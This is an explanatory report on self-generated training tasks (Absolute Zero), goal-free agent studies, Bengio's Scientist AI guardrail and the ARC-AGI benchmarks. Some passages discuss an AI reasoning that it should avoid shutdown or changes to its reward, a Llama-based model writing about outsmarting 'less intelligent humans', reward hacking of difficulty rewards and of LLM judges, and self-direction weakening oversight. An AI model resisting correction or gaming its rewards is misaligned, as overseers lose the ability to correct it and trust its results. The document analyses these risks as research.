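Each task involves a program, an input and the output that the program gives for that input. Take a program that adds up the even numbers in a list, so that the input [3, 4, 6] gives 10. The model practises three kinds of reasoning on it:

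- In deduction, it sees the program and [3, 4, 6] and has to predict 10.
- In abduction, it sees the program and 10 and has to find an input that gives 10. Any such input counts, including [10] or [2, 8].
- In induction, it sees some inputs and outputs with a short description and has to write the program. Python then tests that program on examples the model hasn't seen.

As proposer, the model writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program on the input to get the output, so the proposer doesn't need to produce the right answer itself. Python discards programs that crash, use packages on a banned list, or give different outputs when run twice. The prompt includes some of the model's earlier tasks and an instruction to write something different. The only starting example people supplied was a function that returns its input unchanged.

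The solver earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The proposer's reward depends on how the solver does. If the solver gets a share s of its attempts right, the proposer earns

r = 1 − s, or 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

If the solver makes eight attempts, the proposer earns 0.875 for a task solved once, 0.5 for one solved four times, and 0.125 for one solved seven times. It earns nothing for a task that the solver always or never solves.

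This rule favours fairly hard tasks. If the solver's true chance of success is p, the average of 1 − s is 1 − p. From that one has to subtract the cases in which all eight attempts fail, because these pay 0 instead of 1. The average reward is therefore

(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸

which is highest, at 0.65, when p is about 0.26. A task that the solver gets right half the time earns about 0.50 on average. One that it gets right 1% of the time earns only 0.07, because the eight attempts usually all fail.

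Zhao and colleagues call this a learnability reward, but it measures difficulty, and a task can stay difficult without the solver learning anything from it. A program that returned a random whole number from 1 to 4 would earn close to the maximum however long the solver practised, which is the problem learning progress was meant to solve. Running every program twice and comparing the outputs would catch this one only three times in four.

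### Scores against human-made problems

The main comparison used versions of Qwen2.5, an open model with 7 billion weights. Zhao and colleagues compared their system with ten models that other groups had trained on human-made problems. The coding column averages three tests, the mathematics column averages six, and the last column gives the mean of those two averages.

| Model | Human-made problems in reward training | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
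|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, the starting point | none | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| CodeR1 | 12,000 | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| PRIME-Zero | 484,000 | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |
| Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |

Absolute Zero came first overall and in coding, though its 0.3-point lead in coding is too small to mean much. Several models trained on mathematics problems beat it at mathematics.

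More interestingly, practice on code raised the mathematics score by 15.2 points. Zhao and colleagues contrast this with an average gain of 0.65 points for models trained on human coding problems. That comparison favors their system, because four of those six models started from a version of Qwen that had already had instruction training and scored 37.0 on mathematics. The two that started from the same Coder version as Absolute Zero gained 3.6 and 4.6 points. Absolute Zero still gained much more, but its final score of 39.1 is only about two points above that of the instruction-trained version. Much of its gain may have come from drawing out mathematics that the model had learned in pretraining.

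Zhao and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered. A general version of Qwen scored 46.8 overall with the full method. It scored 45.4 when they prompted the proposer without training it, 43.8 when they left the model's earlier tasks out of the prompt, and 43.3 when it practised only deduction. Training the proposer therefore mattered least, and most of the benefit came from a varied supply of tasks with checked answers.

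### Training that collapses

The checks are essential. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a model of this kind to predict what programs print, starting from 14% accuracy. When a filter admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice, accuracy rose to between 67% and 71% under every reward they tried. One of those rewards scored each answer only by how many of the 16 answers in its group agreed with it, regardless of whether it was correct. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 1% under every reward.

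The agreement reward gives full marks to sixteen identical wrong answers, and vague or broken tasks are the easiest to agree on. Checking answers against Python's output didn't help either, because the unfiltered pool filled up with programs whose output changes from run to run, so the "right" answer was partly random. Letting through 5% of the programs that failed the filter widened the gap between agreement and correctness from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on separate tests still looked normal, so test scores alone would not have shown that the trouble had started.

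Later systems that extend the recipe include R-Zero, which trains a challenger and a solver from one base model, and Agent0, which does something similar for agents that use tools, according to the review *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026). Keeping the tasks varied has proved hard. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that proposers stop producing new kinds of question early in training, around when solvers stop improving, and that the usual measures of diversity miss this. *R-Diverse* (2026) calls the problem "Diversity Illusion", where questions look different but exercise the same skills. A related method, training a model on answers it has selected itself, also levels off. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026), Yu, Mou and colleagues found that it raised a 7-billion-weight mathematics model's score from 45.3 to 50.6 in three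 rounds, with little or no gain after that.

The method is also weakest where human data are hardest to replace. Python can't check the quality of a short story, so another model has to judge it. Yu and colleagues tested such judges on 150 cases in which length, formatting or a confident tone might mislead them. GPT-5.1 preferred the right answer in 54% of cases, and in 75% when given written criteria. A solver rewarded on these judgments has many opportunities for reward hacking.

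### Agents with nothing to do

Everything in Absolute Zero serves a goal its designers set, which is to get better at reasoning about code. The prompt for Voyager, a Minecraft agent from 2023, gave GPT-4 a looser goal, to discover as many different things as possible. GPT-4 proposed each task based on the agent's inventory and surroundings, wrote code to carry it out, and saved the code that worked for later use.

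Researchers have since removed the aim as well, to see what a model does without one. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, gave Qwen3-4B the ability to run code and to read and write files, and told it to be curious and propose its own tasks. It chose to write a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker and a Celsius-to-Fahrenheit converter. If it didn't record that it had finished a task, it set itself the same task again. It didn't look at the files around it unless the prompt suggested it, and then it often read the same ones repeatedly. The observations are informal, and the model is far smaller than current commercial ones.

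Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six larger models three times each. The prompt said that they had no task and could do what they wanted. They could store notes and message a human operator, who only replied when asked, and they worked for ten cycles, each starting from the notes of the last. Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns:

| Model | Carried out a project | Ran experiments on itself | Philosophised about its own nature |
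|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In one run, o3 invented a variant of an algorithm based on how ants lay scent trails, adding a scent that warns ants away. It wrote a simulation that it couldn't run and found four bugs by working through the code in its notes. In another run, Gemini incorrectly predicted what it would do first in the next cycle. The low-randomness settings probably made runs of the same model more alike, although Grok still produced all three patterns.

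The island agents of Cloos and colleagues did better than newcomers on some of the four tests but not all. When the task was to build as many five-block towers as possible, eight of the thirteen experienced agents built more than two, compared with two of the thirteen newcomers. The experienced agents also got an average of 10.3 objects onto the island's highest point, against 3.5 for the newcomers. The groups were about equal at building the tallest single tower. Six of the agents discovered that an object thrown in mid-jump flies much higher, which the simulator's developers had not known. Without its note on that technique, one agent took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to throw a block onto the high point.

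The agents' behaviour depended partly on the model. Five agents running GPT-5.5 and five running Kimi K2.6 did far fewer kinds of thing than the Claude agents. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower, and they spent more of their time resting or tidying their files. Five Claude agents that were not described as curious and easily bored took up about as wide a range of activities as those that were.

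### Echoes of training text

Much of this seems to reflect what the models have read. Leap-year checkers and temperature converters are standard beginners' exercises, and Nachkov and colleagues attribute the choice to training data. Szeider likewise thinks training on human text most plausibly explains the philosophising. When Yu and colleagues asked several models for 1,000 questions each without giving examples, each model kept to its own region of possible topics. On an estimate of the effective number of distinct kinds of question, DeepSeek-V4 scored 12.0 and GPT-5.5 scored 11.1. The best of four methods that used 175 human-written examples scored 29.1. *Tool-R0* (2026), a method for training agents to use tools, addresses this narrowness by specifying the subject and number of steps for each task instead of relying on the model to vary them.

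But the origin of a goal doesn't determine whose goal it is. Bowling with a rock is plainly borrowed from human culture, and so are most of the games children play. It seems more useful to ask what the agent does with a goal once it has one. Some of the island agents revised their goals after seeing what happened. One celebrated a juggling record of fifty catches, then worked out that it had been grabbing the cube again before the cube had left its hands, so it cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. That would be hard to explain as copying a stock activity from training text, although the habit of checking one's work may well come from there.

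None of the three studies tested whether an agent would keep a goal when doing so had a downside, such as having to delay an instruction so that it could finish what it had started. Agents on the island could drop a goal without penalty. The experiments therefore support the claim that current models can generate and revise goals when left alone, but provide little evidence about whether they have final goals that would compete with a user's.

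### The case for leaving goals to people

The best results of 2026 came from agents working on problems that people had chosen. OpenAI told its agents to settle whether fluid flows can break down, and Alpöge picked the Riemann hypothesis. The agents chose subgoals but did not need to choose the main question.

Zhao and colleagues answer that an AI more capable than people might learn little from the tasks that people can think of. That may be true of practice problems, which a model can supply for itself, but it is less convincing for final goals. People still have many open problems to solve, diseases to cure and kitchens to clean, and anyone can state a goal without knowing how to reach it. On present evidence, the useful part of this agenda is having models set their own practice problems to work towards goals that people choose.

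Autonomous goals also carry risks that automatic practice mostly avoids. Cloos and colleagues warn that self-direction can conflict with following instructions and weaken oversight. They want agents to play only in places built for it, because a car shouldn't improvise on the road. Even Absolute Zero, whose aims were fixed, had what Zhao and colleagues call an "uh-oh moment", when a version based on the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model wrote while reasoning that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Although nobody had asked for anything like it, one strange passage from a small model is poor evidence of any intention.

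### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio questions whether the most capable systems should be agents at all. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and answers questions but has no goals in the world. Its world model generates theories that could explain the data, and its inference system uses those theories to give the probability of an answer. Bengio thinks this would keep most of what people want from advanced AI, such as faster science, because a system can understand how a disease works without having goals.

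The same system could act as a guardrail for agents that other people build. It would estimate the chance that a proposed action does harm by averaging over every theory that fits the data:

P(harm | action) = Σ P(theory | data) · P(harm | action, theory)

Suppose the household robot proposes to run the dishwasher overnight after finding a puddle. The guardrail estimates a 70% chance that somebody spilled a drink and a 30% chance that a pipe leaks. Running the dishwasher floods the kitchen with probability 0.01 if it was a spill and 0.5 if it was a leak. The total risk of flooding is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.5 ≈ 0.16, so a guardrail with a limit of 5% would block the action. A system that used only the most likely explanation would estimate the risk at 1% and allow it.

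Silver and Sutton argue that an agent that never tests its beliefs against the world becomes an echo chamber of existing human knowledge, which implies an objection to a Scientist AI. A Scientist AI could suggest experiments for people to run, which answers the objection in a hospital, where trials take months anyway. But in software, where an agent can run thousands of tests an hour, waiting for a person would slow it down a lot, and companies would be tempted to remove the person. That would be easy, because anyone could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking which action is most likely to achieve some goal and carrying out the answer.

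Another reply is that agents may develop goals that nobody trained them to have. A robot that has to keep a kitchen in order for a year needs to keep its battery charged, preserve its notes and stay switched on. Nobody gave it the goal of staying on, but a good enough planner might work out that it should avoid being switched off because it couldn't do its job. If so, letting people set the goals and training agents only to pursue them wouldn't stop agents from forming other goals. This is a problem for developers who want capable agents with human-chosen aims, but it strengthens Bengio's case against building such agents.

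These studies provide little direct evidence either way. None of Szeider's 18 agents asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after its session ended, but they had only ten cycles and a notebook, and nothing at stake.

Silver and Sutton admit that agents which act alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene. They expect the slowness of trials in the physical world to partly compensate by limiting the pace of any runaway improvement, but this limit doesn't apply to models practising on code. They also argue that people can correct a bad reward as they go, and would change the reward of a system making too many paperclips long before it used up the Earth's resources. They concede that this isn't guaranteed to work. It also depends on the agent accepting the correction, and a robot that had worked out why it should avoid the off switch would have the same reason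 to avoid a change to its reward.

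## Unfamiliar games without instructions: the ARC-AGI tests

A model that trains on problems it generates itself improves at the kinds of problem it can generate. François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system handles problems that neither it nor its developers could prepare for. In 2019 he proposed that intelligence is efficiency in acquiring new skills. A program that has played millions of games of Go can beat any person, but its skill is poor evidence of how fast it would learn a game it had never seen. ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded to run the tests, therefore defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, so a system that needed a thousand times as much experience would not qualify.

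### Puzzles on coloured grids

In the first version, ARC-AGI-1, each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. One pair might show a blue ring and then the same ring with its inside filled in yellow. The solver has to work out the rule and gets two attempts at applying it to a new grid. According to Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, every puzzle follows a different rule, and the only knowledge needed is what children typically have by age four, such as what an object is.

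Scaling up pretraining raised scores only from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times the computation. The following March, ARC Prize released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles take people about five minutes each, compared with 30 seconds for the first version. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the publicly released o3 scored 53% on the old puzzles and 3% on the new ones. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 had scored 98.5% and 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

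Some of that improvement may come from practice on similar puzzles. Developers can have a model generate millions of grid puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on them. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation argues that this has happened, intentionally or not. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC-AGI's colour code, referring to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the test.

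### A game about a bucket

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games, 110 of them kept private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The prompt tells a model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but not what the keys do or what counts as winning. The games use no words, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

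The game cd82 has six levels and involves a bucket, some paint and a small picture in the top left corner. To solve it, a player needs the four abilities that ARC Prize wants to measure:

- Exploration: pressing each key shows that one rotates the bucket and another dips it in paint.
- Modelling: a few dips show that the direction the bucket faces decides which side gets the paint.
- Goal-setting: the player has to guess that the task is to reproduce the picture in the corner.
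- Planning: the player then works out the shortest series of turns and dips that does so.

ARC Prize associates goal-setting with an agent's "own intrinsic drive", but the games' designers have fixed what counts as winning, so the agent infers a goal rather than forming one.

The score depends on the number of actions. If the median person who finished a level took h actions and the agent took a, the agent earns

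S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

for that level, and nothing for a level it doesn't finish. Thinking is free, since only moves in the game count. Later levels count for more, with level 6 worth six times as much as level 1. Suppose the median person needs 20 actions on every level of cd82. An agent that takes 40 on the first level and 20 on each of the next four, and then fails the sixth, scores (1 × 0.25 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5)/21, or about 68%. ARC Prize stops a run that uses five times as many actions as the median person on one level, so trying everything at random earns almost nothing.

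The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each one, but individuals do much worse. According to figures in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, eight of the 11 people who tried the game cd82 finished it, but across all 25 public games people finished only 145 of 342 attempts. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on those games. A score of 100% means roughly matching the median successful player on every level, which hardly anyone could do across all the games.

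### How models failed in the spring

The best model scored 0.5% when the test came out. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 recorded attempts by two slightly later models. The most common failure, which it calls "true local effect, false world model", was to learn what individual actions do without working out how to play the game. In the game cd82, Claude Opus 4.7 had found the rotating key by its fourth action and seen the paint key work by its sixth, but it never combined the two into a plan to turn the bucket and then dip it.

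GPT-5.5 often mistook the games for famous ones. It treated cd82 as a game about falling sand or flooding areas with colour, and another as Breakout, and used its moves to test the wrong ideas. Winning a level could also reinforce a mistake. Opus finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly assuming that a click teleported its character, since the level was easy enough to win without knowing the real rule. The second level required that rule, which involved pushing and matching shapes, and Opus never recovered.

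### What the harness remembers

Scores then rose quickly, but ARC Prize has published them under two harnesses that give very different results. The table shows scores on the 55 semi-private games, which the foundation uses to test commercial models.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
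| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) gives the latest scores on the Standard harness, which rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in less than two months. Press reports often compare Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, but Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that these scores come from two different tests.

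The dispute began in July with OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI had noticed that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving it only its past moves and brief visible notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest parts. A screen has 4,096 cells, so the model could see at most about 43 screens. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced old turns with summaries, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much.

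*When the harness decides success* (Lencevicius, 2026) tested how losing early history affects an agent. In short artificial tasks, a small model had to use a fact that it had seen many steps earlier. It succeeded in 200 of 200 episodes with its full history, but in only 15 of 200, about what guessing would give, when the harness had dropped the early steps. If it could look the dropped fact up again, it always did so and always succeeded. An agent can't look up a rule that it has worked out by experiment. In cd82, for example, the screen shows the bucket but not what the agent has learned about it, and repeating the experiment uses up actions.

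Lencevicius then investigated the causes of the 63-point gap between the two harnesses for Gemini 3.8 Flash on four of the games. Summarising old turns and inviting the model to take notes closed 86% of the gap, even though no private reasoning was kept. Summaries without that invitation closed 43%. Each set-up was run only once, so the exact shares could easily change, but the results suggest that most of what the Standard harness loses is memory that the model could have written down in plain text.

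Chollet accepted part of OpenAI's complaint. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses built for the test or containing knowledge of its format, but allows general settings that any customer can use. ARC Prize now reports scores for both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. It keeps the Standard harness because that harness gives every model the same interface, and because ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to win using only its own visible notes. The Provider Adapter seems the fairer comparison with people, since human testers could remember their thoughts from one key press to the next.

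With the adapter, Astra hardly needed to reason at length before acting. It scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% at maximum effort without the adapter.

### Astra's notes

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI learned to finish the games, but leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game's rules.

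Astra kept notes in its own shorthand. In a game with mechanisms that grow and shrink, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered plan in which 8 and 10 stand for the colours of two mechanisms. In another game, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" recorded the turn, the player's position, that it was carrying nothing and which way it faced. Opus had lacked something close to this in cd82, where a note linking the bucket's direction to the painted side could have gone straight into a plan.

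ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness from outside researchers that let it run code, and Astra wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols, and used a fourth to check its predictions against the screen. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results separately.

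### Symbols or scale

Marcus calls it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds and manipulates symbolic world models. The remark is from his "Hot take on GPT-6 Astra", which gleem quotes in *On Progress Toward AGI* on a physics forum.

Earlier in the year, symbolic models that people had designed into the harness did help a great deal. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test it against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 95.35%. The public games are easier than the private ones and open for anyone to study, so such scores probably overstate how well the method would do on new games. ARC Prize's researchers had already found that one such harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1%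 on one game but left it at 0% on another.

These results can be read as support for scaling, because people had to supply less and less of this structure. An early NVIDIA system used six specialised agents and a 4,690-line engine for testing models of the game. According to *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), a later version needed one agent and 50 lines of instructions, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% with it. By September, Astra was writing symbolic models without a harness that instructed it to. Tufa Labs won the first prize for offline systems in June. ARC Prize reports that the lab attributed its gains to better base models and image input, and found that hand-made tools made its system worse.

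Both readings fit the facts if they concern different questions. Marcus was right that compact symbolic models are a good way to handle an unfamiliar game, and others were right to expect general training to produce them, at least here, since nobody designed Astra's shorthand. But it isn't certain that the shorthand caused the high scores. Lencevicius's result shows that written notes matter, but not that symbolic notes work better than ordinary sentences. To find out, someone would have to run Astra on the Standard harness with and without permission to use its shorthand.

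### Offline systems

ARC Prize also runs a yearly competition in which systems work without internet access on limited hardware, so entrants can't use the leading commercial models. In the ARC-AGI-3 contest, systems have nine hours on one graphics card to play the whole set of games. According to the 4 December results in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25%, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner, and three other teams also passed 85%. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, but nobody won its $700,000 grand prize.

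Banwait (2026) reports in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* that Tufa's winning system in June scored only 1.21% on the hidden games. Banwait's own entry scored 16.53%. He blames perception for most failures. When Gemini 3.1 Pro got the screen of a maze game as a table of numbers, it used 200 to 300 actions without finishing the first level. Given a picture, it finished in 12 to 24 actions, and when it could also write code it needed six, compared with about ten for a person. Each setup was tried only once. Astra plays almost perfectly from a text version of the screen, so perception is probably a bottleneck only for weaker models.

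Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, scored 87.22% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard and 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. He compressed an open model with 176 billion weights to fit the hardware. While playing, his agents test guesses about the rules in short bursts of actions and save confirmed rules, rejected rules and useful scripts to files. The model's weights never change in response to a game. He credits the results to many separate improvements rather than any single one.

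Much smaller systems have done respectably on the puzzles. In 2025, a network with 7 million weights and no pretraining reached 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger used a program with no neural network that searches for the shortest rule that explains the examples. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time on each. Combined with the neural network that won in 2025, it reached 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. The symbolic program therefore improved that network's score, though the combination is far below what larger networks now manage.

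### Good at puzzles, bad at games

Of the two newest tests, ARC-AGI-2 consists of puzzles and ARC-AGI-3 of games, and a model can do well on the first and badly on the second. In October 2026 the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% and 2.6%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did only slightly better than Inkling on the puzzles, with 83.9%, but scored 72.4% on the games. ARC Prize lists no model that is good at the games and bad at the puzzles.

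The obvious explanation is that inferring a rule from examples is a different ability from working out which examples to look for. In the puzzles, someone has already chosen the informative examples, whereas a cd82 player has to produce them by pressing keys, remember the results and notice which ones matter. If this explanation is right, training on the first ability doesn't automatically bring the second, which fits Pearl's distinction between observing and intervening.

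Other explanations are possible. A model that had practised on millions of generated grid puzzles would score well on ARC-AGI-2 without being especially good at learning new things. The harness may also matter, and the results page doesn't show which one produced each score. The gap can also close. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on the puzzles and 7.8% on the games in July, and its successor scored almost perfectly on both in September. Frieder's results show that an open model can do well at the games with suitable training and software. The scores of DeepSeek and Inkling are therefore better evidence of how those models were prepared than of a limit on what open models can learn.

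### Closed worlds with fixed goals

ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI, because the games have a narrow format, deterministic and closed-ended rules, and goals fixed in advance.

Because the games are deterministic, a single trial can show what an action does, as when a player turns the bucket in cd82. A household robot, by contrast, would need well over a hundred attempts to find out whether a new glove raises its chance of gripping a wet glass from 60% to 70%. The repair tasks in ACED have similarly noisy data, and GPT-6 Astra did far worse on them, partly because it lost track of its earlier results, as it did on the Standard harness.

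Every game also has a fixed winning state, and the software signals when the player reaches it. A robot that has to keep a kitchen in order gets no such signal. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas as well as discovering rules that a designer has hidden.

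## How researchers argue about priorities

ARC Prize's plan to test for new ideas in its next benchmark reflects a judgement about what AI still lacks. Laboratories, universities and investors make similar judgements when they choose what to work on. Theorems and experiments on the four ingredients rarely settle the choice, because an ingredient can be necessary for general AI and still be a poor thing to work on now. It may arrive without extra work, or nobody may know how to make progress on it.

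### Bottlenecks, neglect, scaling and enablers

In April 2026 Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, named computation as the biggest bottleneck to general AI, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). A bottleneck limits progress until it improves, so such a claim is wrong if progress continues while the supposed bottleneck stays the same. By this test, pretraining was not the bottleneck in 2025. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

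The same test for computation is whether large gains are possible on a fixed budget. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found some by training small models with the public recipes and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, better data was worth as much as 12 times the computation, and better model recipes were worth 3.7 times. This only partly counts against Hassabis, because finding such improvements also takes a lot of computation.

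A second common argument is that an ingredient is neglected. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most funding goes into scaling models of text, images and video, and very little into the new science that Hassabis thinks general AI needs. Spending figures could refute this argument, as could evidence that extra money for the neglected work achieves little. The post also describes these research problems as decades old, which suggests some are hard as well as underfunded.

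Others argue that scaling will not produce a particular ingredient. Marcus, for example, predicted that systems without built-in cognitive models would keep making GPT-2's mistakes, but a larger model stopped making them, which refuted the prediction. Such arguments are testable only if they specify what is being scaled. More patient records of the same kind can't show whether kidney stone size affects the choice of treatment or the other way round, but a larger training set that includes reports of experiments might.

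Finally, an ingredient may matter because it makes the others work. AAAI (2025), a scientific society for AI research, makes this argument for embodiment in the embodied AI chapter of its report on the future of the field. It argues that systems that passively read or watch typically learn correlations, whereas embodied agents can learn, test and revise causal models. It concedes that a body is not strictly necessary for this. Agents that diagnose faults by running experiments in software also count against the argument, unless an otherwise similar agent with a body does much better.

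### What 475 researchers expected

AAAI published its report in March 2025, together with a survey of its community. Of the 475 respondents, about a fifth were students, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. Slightly more than half were in North America. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% said scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce general AI.

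Another question was what minimum percentage of symbolic techniques human-level reasoning would require. Of those who answered, 61.8% put it at 50% or more, including 24.8% who put it at 75% or more. But respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, and only slightly over 55% chose reasoning, so the 61.8% represents about 160 people. Only 31% answered the questions on embodiment. Three quarters of them agreed that embodiment is important for future AI research, but people who care about robots were probably more likely to choose that topic.

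It is also unclear what "50% symbolic" means. The Riemann proof is almost entirely symbolic if measured by lines of text, since it consists of Lean code, but its ideas came mostly from a neural network and a mathematician. Only 23.7% of the respondents on reasoning thought a process had to use a formal system and solver to count as reasoning. The answers therefore show broad support for hybrid systems but not what those systems should contain.

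Four months after the report appeared, language models earned gold-medal scores at the Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs in ordinary prose. That is strong evidence against the 50% estimate for competition mathematics. But symbolic methods became more useful in 2026, when proofs grew too long for people to check.

The 76% is harder to judge because "current approaches" has two plausible meanings. If respondents meant making pretrained networks larger, they had a point. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that most of the company's progress in that period came from training after pretraining. If they meant the whole method, including reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the results of 2026 make their pessimism look much less justified.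 Reasoning models were already available when the report came out, so respondents could have meant either.

### Newer surveys

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute polled its panel of experts and skilled forecasters. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that the panel's median date for general AI was 2050. The institute defined general AI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. Because this definition excludes physical work, the forecast is relevant to embodiment only if a machine needs a body to do desk work. Lee contrasts this forecast with the *State of AI Report 2026*, which predicts general AI in 2027 without defining it.

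Another panel, convened by Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, reported on 10 November 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, it concluded that scaling is running short of new, high-quality data and that computation for leading models costs too much. It expects the next phase to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and giving models more time to reason. Michael Wooldridge, who chaired the panel, had also served on AAAI's panel, so the two are not independent. The panel warned that its report "will be out of date by the time you read it". Twelve days later OpenAI published figures showing that its pretraining was improving faster than before.

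Experts have also tended to underestimate the speed of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected too little, and superforecasters even less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to discount late dates for more capable AI somewhat, but the experts may still be right about which abilities are missing.

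### Hassabis's list

In a January 2025 interview quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post, Hassabis said that AI still lacked reasoning, hierarchical planning and long-term memory. Hierarchical planning means breaking a plan into steps and those into smaller steps, as when "clean the kitchen" becomes "mop the floor" and then "fill the bucket". He also wanted systems that could invent hypotheses, and asked whether a system that plays Go at world-champion level could have invented Go. On a later podcast he added world models and continual learning, which means learning all the time instead of only during occasional training runs.

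His list includes reasoning, as well as world models, which cover much of what people want from causal models and embodiment. It also includes memory and continual learning, which are not among the four ingredients. Having a body and choosing one's own final goals are not on his list.

*被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程浅, 2026) describes a test of invention that Hassabis proposed in February 2026. Developers would train a system only on scientific knowledge from before 1901 and see whether it could derive Einstein's results of 1905, including special relativity. Success would be very hard to explain as recall, but failure would be less informative because far less text survives from before 1901 than modern models learn from, and models trained on little text are generally weaker.

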